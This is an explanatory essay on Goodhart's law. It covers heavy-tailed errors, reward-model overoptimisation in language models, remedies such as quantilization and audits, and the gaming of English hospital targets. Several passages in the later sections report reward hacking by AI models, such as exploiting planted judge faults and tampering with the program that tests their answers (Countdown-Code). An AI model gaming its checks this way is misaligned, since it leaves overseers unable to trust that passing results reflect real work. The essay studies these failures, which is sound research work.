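A regulator who knows why a metric fails still has to decide how hard to optimise it. With normally distributed noise, a wider search always found a better candidate, but in Garrabrant's circle example, further optimisation first raised the goal and then lowered it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimisation of the metric does nothing for the goal, and *strong* when it damages the goal.

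Stronger optimisation can do damage in two senses. It can push the value of the goal below its peak, which means the regulator should have stopped sooner, or below its starting level, which means the regulator should never have used the metric. Several results with alarming names show only the first kind of damage.

### How the tail of the error matters

El-Mhamdi and Hoang start from M = G + X, where X is an error independent of the goal, and ask what happens as the regulator raises the threshold for M. The answer depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, they become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. For example, under a power law where the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, doubling x makes such an error only eight times rarer, however large x already is. The normal distribution is *light-tailed*.

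Suppose half of the candidates have a goal of 0 and half have a goal of 2, so the average goal is 1. The table gives the average goal of those who pass each threshold. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 2. The chance that an exponential error exceeds a given size halves with each extra point. The power-law errors follow the power law above and are never below 1. In the last column, candidates with a goal of 0 have power-law errors and those with a goal of 2 have normal errors.

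| Lowest score accepted | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error | Power-law error only if the goal is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.64 | 1.60 | 1.93 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 1.89 | 1.60 | 1.54 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 1.60 | 1.32 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.16 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.03 | 0.00 |

To score 20, a candidate with a goal of 2 needs an error of 18, and a candidate with a goal of 0 needs an error of 20. If errors are normal, the larger error is about 15,000 times rarer, so almost every candidate who passes has the higher goal. If they are exponential, it is four times rarer at every threshold, so raising the threshold doesn't change the average goal of those who pass. Under the power law it is only 1.37 times rarer, so a score of 20 is very weak evidence about the goal.

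El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for goals spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the correlation between metric and goal among the accepted cases is exactly zero beyond a threshold, and the average goal stops changing. With power-law errors, the correlation turns negative. As selection tightens, the average goal rises, drops sharply and ends up where it would have been without selection.

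They also give a rough rule for when the trouble starts in the power-law case. If ρ is the correlation across all candidates, the regulator should accept at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of them, which is about half when ρ is 0.9 and 14% when it is 0.99. To accept only the top 1% safely, the regulator would need a correlation of 0.99995.

These figures depend on the goal having an upper limit. In another of the paper's examples, the goal and the error both follow power laws, but the goal has the thinner tail, and the decline begins only when the regulator accepts about one case in four million. If the goal has the thicker tail, the correlation between the metric and the goal among the top cases approaches 1, and the metric works better as the regulator selects more strictly.

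None of these regulators ends up worse off than one who chose at random. If the error is independent of the goal, a case that scores higher on the goal is always at least as likely to pass the threshold, so the cases that pass cannot be worse on average than the whole pool. In the case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang call strong, the regulator wastes the effort of searching and is worse off only compared with stopping sooner.

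### When the error depends on the goal

The last column of the table differs because large errors are much more common among candidates with the lower goal. A threshold of 6 still helps, but a threshold of 10 admits almost nobody with a goal of 2, and the regulator would have done far better by choosing candidates at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that such harm can be unlimited. In their construction, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but their tails get thicker as the goal gets worse. The average goal value of the accepted cases then falls without limit as the threshold rises. Someone who checked only the average and variance of the errors at each level would miss the problem.

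El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose users grow attached to whatever it has shown them. The metric underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the goal, whereas the version with the highest metric scored only 986. They stress that this is a toy model, but it shows that a fairly high correlation offers little protection when there is a feedback loop.

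*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and defines three outcomes by what happens to the average goal. The law is benign if the correlation among the top cases fades but the goal still approaches its maximum. It is weak if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. By these definitions, the independent power-law case is only weak, because the goal returns to its average.

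They work out two cases. In the first, the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance. Let a be the variance of the goal, b that of the error, and c the covariance between them. At high thresholds, each extra point on the threshold raises the average goal by about

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

If a is 1 and b is 0.25, each extra point on the metric raises the goal by 0.8 when the error is independent of the goal, by 0.71 when c is 0.25, and by 1 when c is −0.25. All three outcomes are benign. The assumption about the variances matters because it guarantees that a + c is positive, which means that the metric and the goal are positively correlated to begin with. If b were 4 and c were −1.5, each extra point would lower the goal by 0.25. But such a metric is negatively correlated with the goal even in ordinary cases, and few people would have picked it.

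In the second case, the goal has an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and large errors occur almost only where the goal is small. A threshold of 100 reduces the average goal to about 1/10,000 if the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², and to about 1/1,000,000 if it falls as 1/x³. The lighter tail does more harm, the reverse of what happened with independent errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi chose this dependence to make the point, so the result cannot show how often similar dependence arises, but it does show that the tail alone is not enough to judge the danger.

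### Goals that compete for the same resources

Raising a metric can cause harm even without noise if it uses up something the goal also needs. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot whose metric covers only some of the attributes that people value. In their example, the attributes are a content platform's advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The total value is the sum of the four, but the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100 because users have limited attention.

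Suppose the platform starts with scores of 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and wellbeing, a total of 16. The metric counts only the first two. As the robot raises them at the expense of the others, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls, returning to 16 when the first two reach 7 and the others drop to 1. The metric peaks when the first two are at 7.07 and the others are at zero, where the total is 14.1, lower than at the start.

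Omitting attributes from the metric is not enough to cause harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot leaves the omitted attributes exactly as they were, and the metric values the others correctly, every gain in the metric is a real gain. Competition between attributes isn't enough either. If each one-point gain in revenue always lowered wellbeing by one point, and both counted equally, the total value would never change.

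The harm arises because each extra point of revenue reduces wellbeing by more than the last. Suppose a platform starts with no revenue and a wellbeing of 10, and the first point of revenue reduces wellbeing by one point, the second by two, the third by three, and so on. Four points of revenue reduce wellbeing to zero, and the sum of revenue and wellbeing falls from 10 to 4. If wellbeing cannot go below zero, the loss stops there. If it can fall to −45, a robot maximising revenue will continue until revenue is 10 and the total is −35.

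The main theorem states these conditions in general form. It requires the possible states with at least a given value to form a *compact* set, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If at least one omitted attribute can also fall low enough, a robot that fully optimises any metric with an omission will push the total below any chosen level. How far an omitted attribute can fall therefore determines how bad the result can be.

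The theorem also assumes that the robot keeps optimising to the end. A platform that stopped when all four attributes were at 5 would have reached the best available outcome using the same flawed metric. The employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model faced a similar trade-off between two tasks, and could limit the damage by paying a smaller bonus.

### Training a model against another model's judgement

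Most of the experiments have used language models, because researchers can optimise a metric as far as they like and measure the goal along the way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. This "gold" model's score was the goal. The gold model also picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used most of those choices to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A smaller model's score was the metric.

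They raised the metric in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The researchers measured optimisation pressure by the *KL divergence*, which expresses how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the gold score closely followed

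d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. Both curves rise, peak and then fall. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The first formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. KL divergence grows very slowly with n, so if the peak came at 1,000 answers, the gain would not disappear until about 50 billion. Going past the peak with best-of-n therefore mostly wastes effort. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model, because each update builds on the last, though it also needs more KL divergence to reach its peak. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so gold scores fell more slowly with them.

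Normally distributed noise alone would not have made the gold score fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because training produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

The gold model is a weak point in the design because the experiment measures how far a small model drifts from a large one, and both may share faults that people would notice. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the judgements people give and what they want. The curve for human preferences could peak earlier than the measured one.

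### Whether heavy tails explain the decline

Developers often penalise KL divergence during training, hoping to keep the model close to answers the reward model can judge. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x², so that an error above a million has a chance of one in a trillion. If training raises that chance to one in ten thousand, the average score rises by at least 100, but the KL divergence is only about 0.002. With normal errors of standard deviation one, the same rise would require a KL divergence of 5,000.

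Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic, but in their result the true value stays at its original level. In the example, 9,999 answers in 10,000 are as good as before, and the developer has gained nothing despite a much higher score.

They then examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked light-tailed on the whole. They also searched for high-scoring strings of text but found none extreme enough to exploit. Using the highest-scoring string for 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

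This leaves the earlier decline unexplained, because Kwa and colleagues also prove that the goal keeps rising if the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They think the errors were not independent, and that whatever wrongly raises a reward model's score also tends to make an answer worse. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

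One of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples shows that light tails are not enough. The goal is normal with a standard deviation of one. The error is normal with a standard deviation of two when the goal lies between −1 and 1, and is otherwise zero. The error averages zero at every level of the goal. But a score of 10 almost always comes from a goal between −1 and 1 plus a huge error, because a true goal of 10 is far rarer. Kwa and colleagues say the top scorers' average goal approaches zero. It actually approaches 1, because cases near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but it does stop rising.

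The position of the peak also depends on how much data the metric rests on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, if the goals of possible answers are normal with standard deviation σ, the gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pN))).

K is the KL divergence, N is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If p is 1, the limit with 600 comparisons is 3.8σ, and increasing K above about 7 cannot raise it. Using 500 times as many comparisons raises the limit to only 5.2σ.

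The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 answers per request. The peak gain grew roughly as the square root of ln N, as predicted, although ln N itself fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model.

In the theory, if a regulator made ideal use of the comparisons, the metric would be the Bayesian estimate with a correct prior. Pushing it too hard would then achieve nothing further, but it would never make the goal fall. Real reward models do worse because their errors are related to which answers training favours.

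### Recent measurements of metric and goal

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to sound like a lawyer. The reward was based on citations, legal jargon and length, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2% while the reward climbed steadily. Accuracy did not improve early in training either. On a smaller test set, it was 50% after 15 of the 476 training steps and 33% after 45.

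Nearly all of the decline came from missing answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but the later figure is based on about 35 answers. The model was instructed to give its answer last, and no response could exceed 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Training lengthened the responses until they reached this limit, which may have cut off the answers. Sahoo and Shenk did not test a higher limit, and they ran the training only once.

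The case fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model well. The 256 tokens were a shared resource, and the answer, which the metric omitted, disappeared. This makes the case good evidence for the mechanism but poor evidence of how much legal ability the language model lost.

Raising the maximum length does not always help. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded separately for searching, for citations that looked well grounded and for the right format. Its reward held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum length did not prevent this decline, which suggests that the reward's design was the cause.

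Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known faults in an AI judge. The judge gave a bonus of 0.5 for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and the researchers tracked the score without the bonus, which stood for the goal. In six of the eight settings, the judge's total kept rising while the score without the bonus fell or levelled off. In the other two, the model never exploited the fault. The table gives results on separate tests for the six settings where it did, alongside those for the original model and one trained with an unaltered judge.

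| Judge used in training | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Unaltered judge | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a format | 27.3 | Not exploited |
| Bonus for blessing phrases | Not exploited | 43.2 |

All six models did worse than they would have with the unaltered judge, but only four ended below the original model. They began to exploit the fault after anywhere from 68 to 478 steps, generally sooner when the irrelevant feature had at first been more common in good answers. A feature that looks harmless, or even helpful, in ordinary cases may therefore be the first that models exploit.

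Results from creative writing are more mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories that an AI judge preferred, and rated the stories with a larger gold judge. With one of the judges that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, the gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501. That was still better than the starting model, because another run that began from the same model never got above 476. Several runs with larger models or judges were still at or near their peak when the measurements ended.

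The judges that reasoned first agreed more often with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories, but models trained with them reached a lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. A judge's accuracy on existing cases was thus a poor guide to how well it would withstand optimisation.

The gold ratings may also be too high, so a rising gold score does not prove progress towards the goal. In one of the successful settings, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. The gold judge was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with readers there 79% of the time, but those readers had never seen thousands of stories with the same opening. When Raychev and colleagues used a different AI judge to compare the two kinds of training, the result was inconclusive.

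Tasks with a checkable answer avoid this problem. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, 2026) gave models a mathematical task in which they could either find the solution or tamper with the program that tested it. The metric was whether the tests passed, and the goal was correct mathematics. Models learned to tamper when as little as 1% of the examples used in earlier training showed tampering, and the behaviour resurfaced during reinforcement learning.

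### How special the conditions for harm are

Optimising an imperfect metric does not always make the goal improve and then worsen. Selecting by a metric does no harm if it overstates every case equally, like the test on which coaching added 15 marks to each pupil's score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point and summarises a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, who found four possible courses for the goal: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. It also reports a case of pure waste, in which a new prompt raised a score for a model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary, but the model became no more precise at finding defects.

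The experiments cannot show how often harm occurs, because several research teams set out to produce it. Wang and colleagues planted the faults in their judge, and Sahoo and Shenk left correctness out of the reward. The theorems don't show it either, since they mostly describe a metric optimised to its limit, and few schools or hospitals go that far.

The goal can end below its starting level only if the error depends on the goal, which is common wherever people or programs produce high scores instead of merely being picked for them. A teacher has limited hours, and the legal model's answers had limited length, so whatever went into the score was no longer available for the goal. Selection from a fixed pool carries less of this risk because nobody has to give anything up to be chosen, but the last column of the first table shows that it can still go badly wrong.

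The claim that stronger optimisation usually ends in harm therefore seems too strong for selection, and closer to the truth for incentives and training. Even there, early optimisation often helps. The platform gained by moving from 16 to 20, and most of the story-writing models improved a great deal before any of them declined.

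## Whether a better metric, less pressure or human judgement keeps the gap small

Optimising an imperfect metric often helps at first, so a regulator may have good reason to keep using it. People disagree about how to keep the gap between the metric and the value small, and their answers tend to depend on what they think widens it.

People who blame the gap on noise or mismeasurement want a better metric, such as a health score that predicts illness instead of cost. Those who blame incentives or excessive optimisation expect any metric to fail under enough pressure, just as teachers would drill pupils for any new test. They would lower the stakes or stop optimising earlier. Others doubt that any set of numbers can capture a goal such as good teaching. They would return the decision to people who can see what the metric misses, such as a head teacher who sits in on lessons.

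Many writers combine these positions. Manheim treats metric design as an engineering problem and draws on all three. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recommends using several metrics, adding qualitative accounts and involving the people a metric will affect. But most of its case studies are of metrics that failed, so they are much better evidence of the problem than of the remedies.

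### Building a better metric

Changing the label removed most of the racial bias from the health-cost score. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* puts the reduction at 86%, but it works out to 84% from the counts that Obermeyer and colleagues report.

That result came from existing records, before any hospital had used the new label to choose patients. It shows that a better label can correct mismeasurement, but not how accurate the label would stay once hospitals used it. If recorded diagnoses brought extra help, clinics would have a reason to record more of them. Manheim describes a similar temptation in American mental health care, where an insurer may refuse to pay for treating generalised anxiety disorder but cover the same treatment for panic disorder. A clinician whose patient cannot otherwise afford care may then adjust the diagnosis.

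If the problem is noise, a second proxy can help, provided its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose the goal and the error in each proxy all have a variance of one. Averaging the two proxies halves the variance of the error and raises the correlation with the goal from 0.71 to 0.82. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates then has an expected goal value of 2.05, compared with 1.77 for one proxy. But if the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because the same coaching raises both scores, the expected value rises only to 1.82.

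Adding metrics can also protect parts of the goal that the existing ones leave out. If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, art counts for nothing. Manheim argues that even a crude measure, such as hours spent on art, would reduce the pressure to drop the subject. Thomas and Uminsky cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. They argue that gaming several metrics at once is harder. That depends on whether the metrics share a weakness, since a school that leaks exam answers can do so in every subject. Each extra test also takes time from teaching.

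Combining the results into one score can create a new error. Suppose rich pupils average 80 and poor pupils 60 in one region, while in another they average 78 and 58. If half of the first region's pupils are rich, its average is 70. If 90% of the second region's pupils are rich, its average is 76, so it ranks higher even though both groups do worse there. Manheim cites an analysis of American states' school rankings that found such reversals. Publishing the groups' results separately avoids the error but makes it harder to rank or reward anyone.

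Before rewarding a metric, a regulator can check whether raising it also raises the goal. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so awards marks for the number of questions they ask. The students may ask pointless questions that get in the way of learning. A school could test the idea by offering the marks in a randomly chosen half of its classes and comparing how much the two halves learn. The evacetrapib trial was a similar check, and it showed that the drug raised HDL cholesterol without preventing heart attacks. Small trials can still miss problems that appear later or at scale. A trial with two windmills would not show how much 200 would slow the wind, and students need time to discover which questions earn marks with the least effort.

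None of these remedies helps a regulator that has not decided what it wants. For example, schools are supposed to prepare pupils for work, encourage curiosity and produce informed citizens, and people disagree about which matters most. Manheim recommends structured discussion and compromise before anyone chooses a metric, and thinks a metric built on incompatible goals is often worse than none.

### Easing the pressure

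A regulator can ease the pressure by weakening rewards, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory often recommends, or by setting a standard instead of asking for as much as possible. Manheim suggests paying a bonus to salespeople who reach a set sales figure, because once they reach it they have less reason to push customers into buying more.

A standard can also become a target. Aviation rules limit how many hours an airline crew may work. Manheim cites the safety specialist Steven Shorrock, who argues that airlines now schedule crews as close to the limit as they can, so some crews may work longer hours than before the limit existed. A standard also gives people no reason to improve once they have met it, which Manheim counts among the weaknesses of carbon credit trading schemes.

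*Quantilization*, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 for AI systems, limits how hard the regulator searches. The regulator ranks a set of ordinary options by score and picks at random from the top fraction, such as the top tenth, instead of taking the highest. Using the top tenth makes any option at most ten times as likely to be picked as in a random draw from the whole set. If one ordinary option in 1,000 would be a disaster, the regulator has at most a one in 100 chance of picking a disaster, even if every disaster scores in the top tenth.

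Picking at random from the top scorers does well when very large errors are common among bad options. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that half of the candidates have a goal value of 2 with normal errors, and half have a goal value of 0 with power-law errors. The highest scorer out of 10,000 will almost always have a goal value of 0, while a random pick from the top 17% has an expected goal value of 1.79.

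Thomas and Uminsky point out that quantilization gives up some value and depends on knowing which set of options is safe to draw from. If the goal and the noise are normal with equal variances, the option that scores best on the metric out of 10,000 has an expected goal value of 2.72, compared with 1.88 for a random pick from the top 1%. The guarantee also fails if people have changed the options in response to the metric. If most applicants in the top tenth have paid for coaching, a random draw from that tenth will usually pick one of them.

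A regulator can also remove the reward and use the metric only to find problems. Manheim suggests that instead of paying bonuses to the best performers, a manager could ask them to mentor colleagues who are falling behind. This should keep the metric informative as long as people trust that nothing else depends on it. But England's phonics check, a reading test for children in their first year of formal schooling, was meant to find those at risk of struggling, and officials soon began using it to judge schools and teachers.

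### Hiding the metric and checking the figures

People can't easily game a metric they don't know. If they understand what the regulator wants, they may pursue that goal itself as their best guess at what will earn a reward. Manheim warns that a metric becomes less secret as people see who gets rewarded, and that it is hard to hide when people have to sit a test or submit data for it. Writing new exam questions each year hides part of the metric, though pupils still learn which types of question to expect.

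Randomness can discourage drilling even when everyone knows the rules. In the earlier example, an hour of drilling on past questions added 2 points to a class's score and an hour of teaching added 1. Suppose that on a test with unfamiliar questions, drilling adds only 0.2 points while teaching still adds 1. If the chance of an unfamiliar test is x, an hour of drilling adds 2 − 1.8x points on average, so teaching adds more once x is above 5/9. Choosing at random which subject to test would not have this effect, because it would reduce the average points from drilling and teaching by the same proportion.

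A regulator can also set each measure's weight after the work is finished, and ignore any measure that people seem to have gamed. Manheim accepts that this delays feedback and can seem unfair. It also lets whoever sets the weights choose them to justify a decision they have already made. Having someone with no stake in the results set the weights, or choosing them at random, would reduce that risk.

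A regulator can check how much of an improvement in test scores is real by giving a random sample of pupils a different test of the same subject, with no consequences for them or their school. If scores on the official test rise by ten points and scores on an equivalent audit test rise by two, most of the gain is probably specific to the official test. However, pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count, and the audit will miss anything that both tests leave out. It also stops being a reliable check once somebody rewards schools for doing well on it.

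### Waiting times in English hospitals

England's health service provides good evidence that a target can help on balance even when some people game it. In 2000 the government announced maximum waits for planned hospital treatment, starting at 18 months in March 2001 and falling in stages to six months in December 2005. It published hospitals' results, gave successful managers more freedom and could dismiss those whose hospitals did badly. Critics nicknamed this regime "targets and terror". Scotland's health service was very similar, but its government did not adopt the regime.

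In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008), Propper, Sutton and colleagues used Scotland to estimate what would have happened in England without the targets. They compared large samples of hospital records from the two years before April 1999 and the four years from April 2000. The table shows the change in waiting times in each country, beyond a trend common to both.

| Point in the distribution of waits | Scotland (days) | England (days) | England relative to Scotland (days) |
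|---|---|---|---|
| Median | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| 75th percentile | 0 | −11 | −11 |
| 90th percentile | +48 | −7 | −55 |
| Mean | +12 | −1 | −13 |

The largest effect, 55 days at the 90th percentile, arises mostly because Scottish waits grew longer, so it measures the benefit of the targets only if English waits would otherwise have grown too. That seems likely, because waits in Wales and Northern Ireland, which also had no such targets, followed similar trends to Scotland's. The 11-day effect at the 75th percentile depends less on this assumption, since Scottish waits at that percentile hardly changed. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, also found that the share of patients in England waiting more than six, nine or twelve months fell relative to Scotland. The estimates varied between published and unpublished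 data, but both showed a fall.

Planned admissions in England rose by 11% relative to Scotland, so hospitals did not shorten waits by treating fewer people. The waiting-time targets had no detectable effect on emergency admissions or the length of hospital stays. Mortality also fell relative to Scotland, although the targets did not reward reducing it. The share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days fell by 2.1 percentage points, from an average of about 16%. Targets for planned treatment seem unlikely to save heart attack patients, so other changes in English health care probably explain at least part of that fall, and may have shortened waits too.

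To separate the effect of the targets from other changes, Propper and colleagues compared English hospitals under different amounts of pressure. They measured pressure by the share of waiting patients who would exceed the target unless the hospital treated them that quarter. For each extra percentage point, an average hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter. It also removed about 14 more people from its waiting list and suspended about 8 more, whose waiting time stopped counting because the hospital classed them as unfit or unavailable. Mortality did not rise with the pressure.

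Propper and colleagues conclude that the removals and suspensions either reflected better management of the lists or were too few to affect patients' health overall. This may be too generous, since there was roughly one extra removal or suspension for every two extra admissions. They acknowledge that their quality measures cover only patients treated in hospital, and that some of those removed may never have been treated there.

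*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collected evidence of gaming under the same regime. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the target counted towards their published rating, some managed only 40%, but afterwards even the worst reached nearly 70%. However, a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Auditors spot-checked 41 hospital trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

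Patient surveys came close to a low-stakes audit of the four-hour target in emergency departments. In 2004–05, hospitals reported meeting the target for 96% of patients, but only 77% of the patients surveyed said they had spent less than four hours there, up from 69% two years earlier. Some of the gap between the two 2004–05 figures may come from patients' memories, or from disagreement about when the four hours began. Davies writes in *Targets alone will not solve the NHS backlog* that there is good evidence that the target substantially reduced mortality.

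Bevan and Hood recommend systematic audits of the data, more uncertainty about how and when inspectors will check, and more face-to-face scrutiny. They don't conclude that England should have abandoned targets. They compare the uncertainty about inspections to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on. At the time, no one was systematically auditing the figures, and much of the evidence of gaming was found by chance. The studies they cite found gaming in anywhere from 7% to 33% of organisations, so nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was real.

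The targets also came with extra money. Propper and colleagues still found an effect on waits after allowing for spending, staffing and medical need, but they think generous funding probably made it easier to reorganise services. The King's Fund's *Strategies to reduce waiting times for elective care* found that successful programmes combined several measures, including enough staff and facilities to meet demand. If a hospital cannot treat patients any faster, it can meet a target only by changing what it counts. By 2024, the English health service was missing nine of its eleven waiting-time targets, according to Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024).

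### What people see that a metric misses

The English ratings also illustrate the case for judgement. Each hospital trust received zero to three stars, based on about 50 kinds of target. A three-star trust could still have a terrible clinical service, and one study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its intensive care for adults. In the 1990s, before the ratings existed, many children died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. Bevan and Hood argue that such deaths would not have damaged the hospital's rating, but that a visiting inspector might have learned of the problem from distressed staff.

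Thomas and Uminsky describe software that grades essays in at least 22 American states and scores them mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. Computer-generated nonsense with plenty of sophisticated words scores well, though it would not fool a human reader.

The hospital in the health-cost study offers a harder test, because its doctors had to choose among many patients. They saw each patient's score and records before deciding whom to enrol in the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the enrolled patients with groups of the same size chosen by simple rules.

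| How patients were chosen | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|
| The programme's actual enrolment | 3.3% |
| At random within each band of the cost score | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health within each band | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 7.6% |

By this measure, the doctors did no better than chance within each band, and their patients were less ill than those with the highest predicted costs, the group that the flawed metric alone would have selected. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors, because eligibility rules also affected enrolment, and the doctors may have chosen patients who were willing to take part or likely to benefit. They could also see the cost score, so their choices don't show how well they would have judged without it.

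Judgement can have the same faults as a metric. The doctors in Florida who missed more strokes in Black patients were using their own judgement about whom to test. Manheim notes that when peers or managers rate one another's work, people may try to win favour or undermine their rivals. Inspectors can miss things, and visiting every hospital or reading every essay costs far more than calculating a score.

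Manheim cites research by Imran Rasul and colleagues, including a study of Nigeria's civil service, as showing that officials are more effective when they have autonomy. But a regulator that gives up its metric still needs some way to tell whether its officials are doing well. Judgement therefore seems most useful for noticing what nobody thought to measure, as at Bristol, and less reliable for ranking many similar cases.

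### A comparison that could settle the dispute

These findings come from different settings, so they don't show which remedy would work best in any one of them. The comparison with Scotland tested a strong target against a weak one, but not against a better metric or a different way of making decisions. A direct test would assign hospitals at random to one of four regimes: the existing metric with strong rewards, an improved metric with strong rewards, the existing metric with weak rewards, and inspection without a published score.

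Researchers would then measure the goal separately and base no rewards on the results. For waiting times, they could follow everyone referred to hospital by a family doctor, including patients removed from the waiting lists, and record their pain, mobility and survival a year later. If patients did best under the improved metric, that would support the case for better measurement. If weak rewards led to longer official waits but healthier patients, that would suggest strong rewards had been diverting effort from care. If patients did best under inspection, the published scores were probably doing more harm than good.

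The trial would have to last several years, because people need time to learn how to game a new metric. It would also need many hospitals, since a difference of a few percentage points in patients' recovery is easy to miss. Keeping the separate measure out of the rewards might be the hardest part, because a health service that found a good measure of recovery would be tempted to set a target for it.
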